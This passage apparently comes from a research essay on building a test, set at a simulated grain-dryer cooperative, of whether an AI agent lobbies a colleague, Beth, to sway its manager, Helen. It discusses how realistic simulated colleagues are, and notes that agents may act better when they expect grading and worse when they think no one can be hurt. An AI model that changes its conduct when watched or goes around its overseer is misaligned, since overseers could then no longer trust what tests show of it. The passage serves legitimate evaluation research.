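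Simulated people may also respond to trust differently from real people. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested eight models on replies from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, half of which had changed the original poster's view. The models misjudged 41 to 46% of the replies, compared with 50% expected by chance, and gave too much weight to signs of credibility, such as professional experience or a cited authority. A simulated Helen might therefore defer to Beth more than a real manager would, which would make the indirect route look better than it is. This is only a guess, because a credential mentioned in a forum post is different from years of good advice.

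Researchers could instead decide in advance how much Helen will change her mind when Beth speaks. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models can follow a stated rule for updating beliefs, while small ones do so less consistently. A fixed amount makes the simulation predictable, but whether going through Beth helps then depends on the amount the researchers chose.

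The grain dryer test avoids most of these problems because its main measure is whom the agent chooses to contact first, before any simulated colleague has replied. Helen and Beth therefore need believable emails, but they don't have to change their minds realistically. What the agent does after Beth answers is less informative, since an unnaturally agreeable Beth could teach it that lobbying works.

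The agent may still suspect that the cooperative is invented. It might then behave better than usual because it expects someone to grade it, or worse because it thinks no one can get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behavior is harder to interpret in that case. A company could repeat the test with its own staff if they agreed to take part and the agent's goal were something minor, such as getting a new coffee machine.
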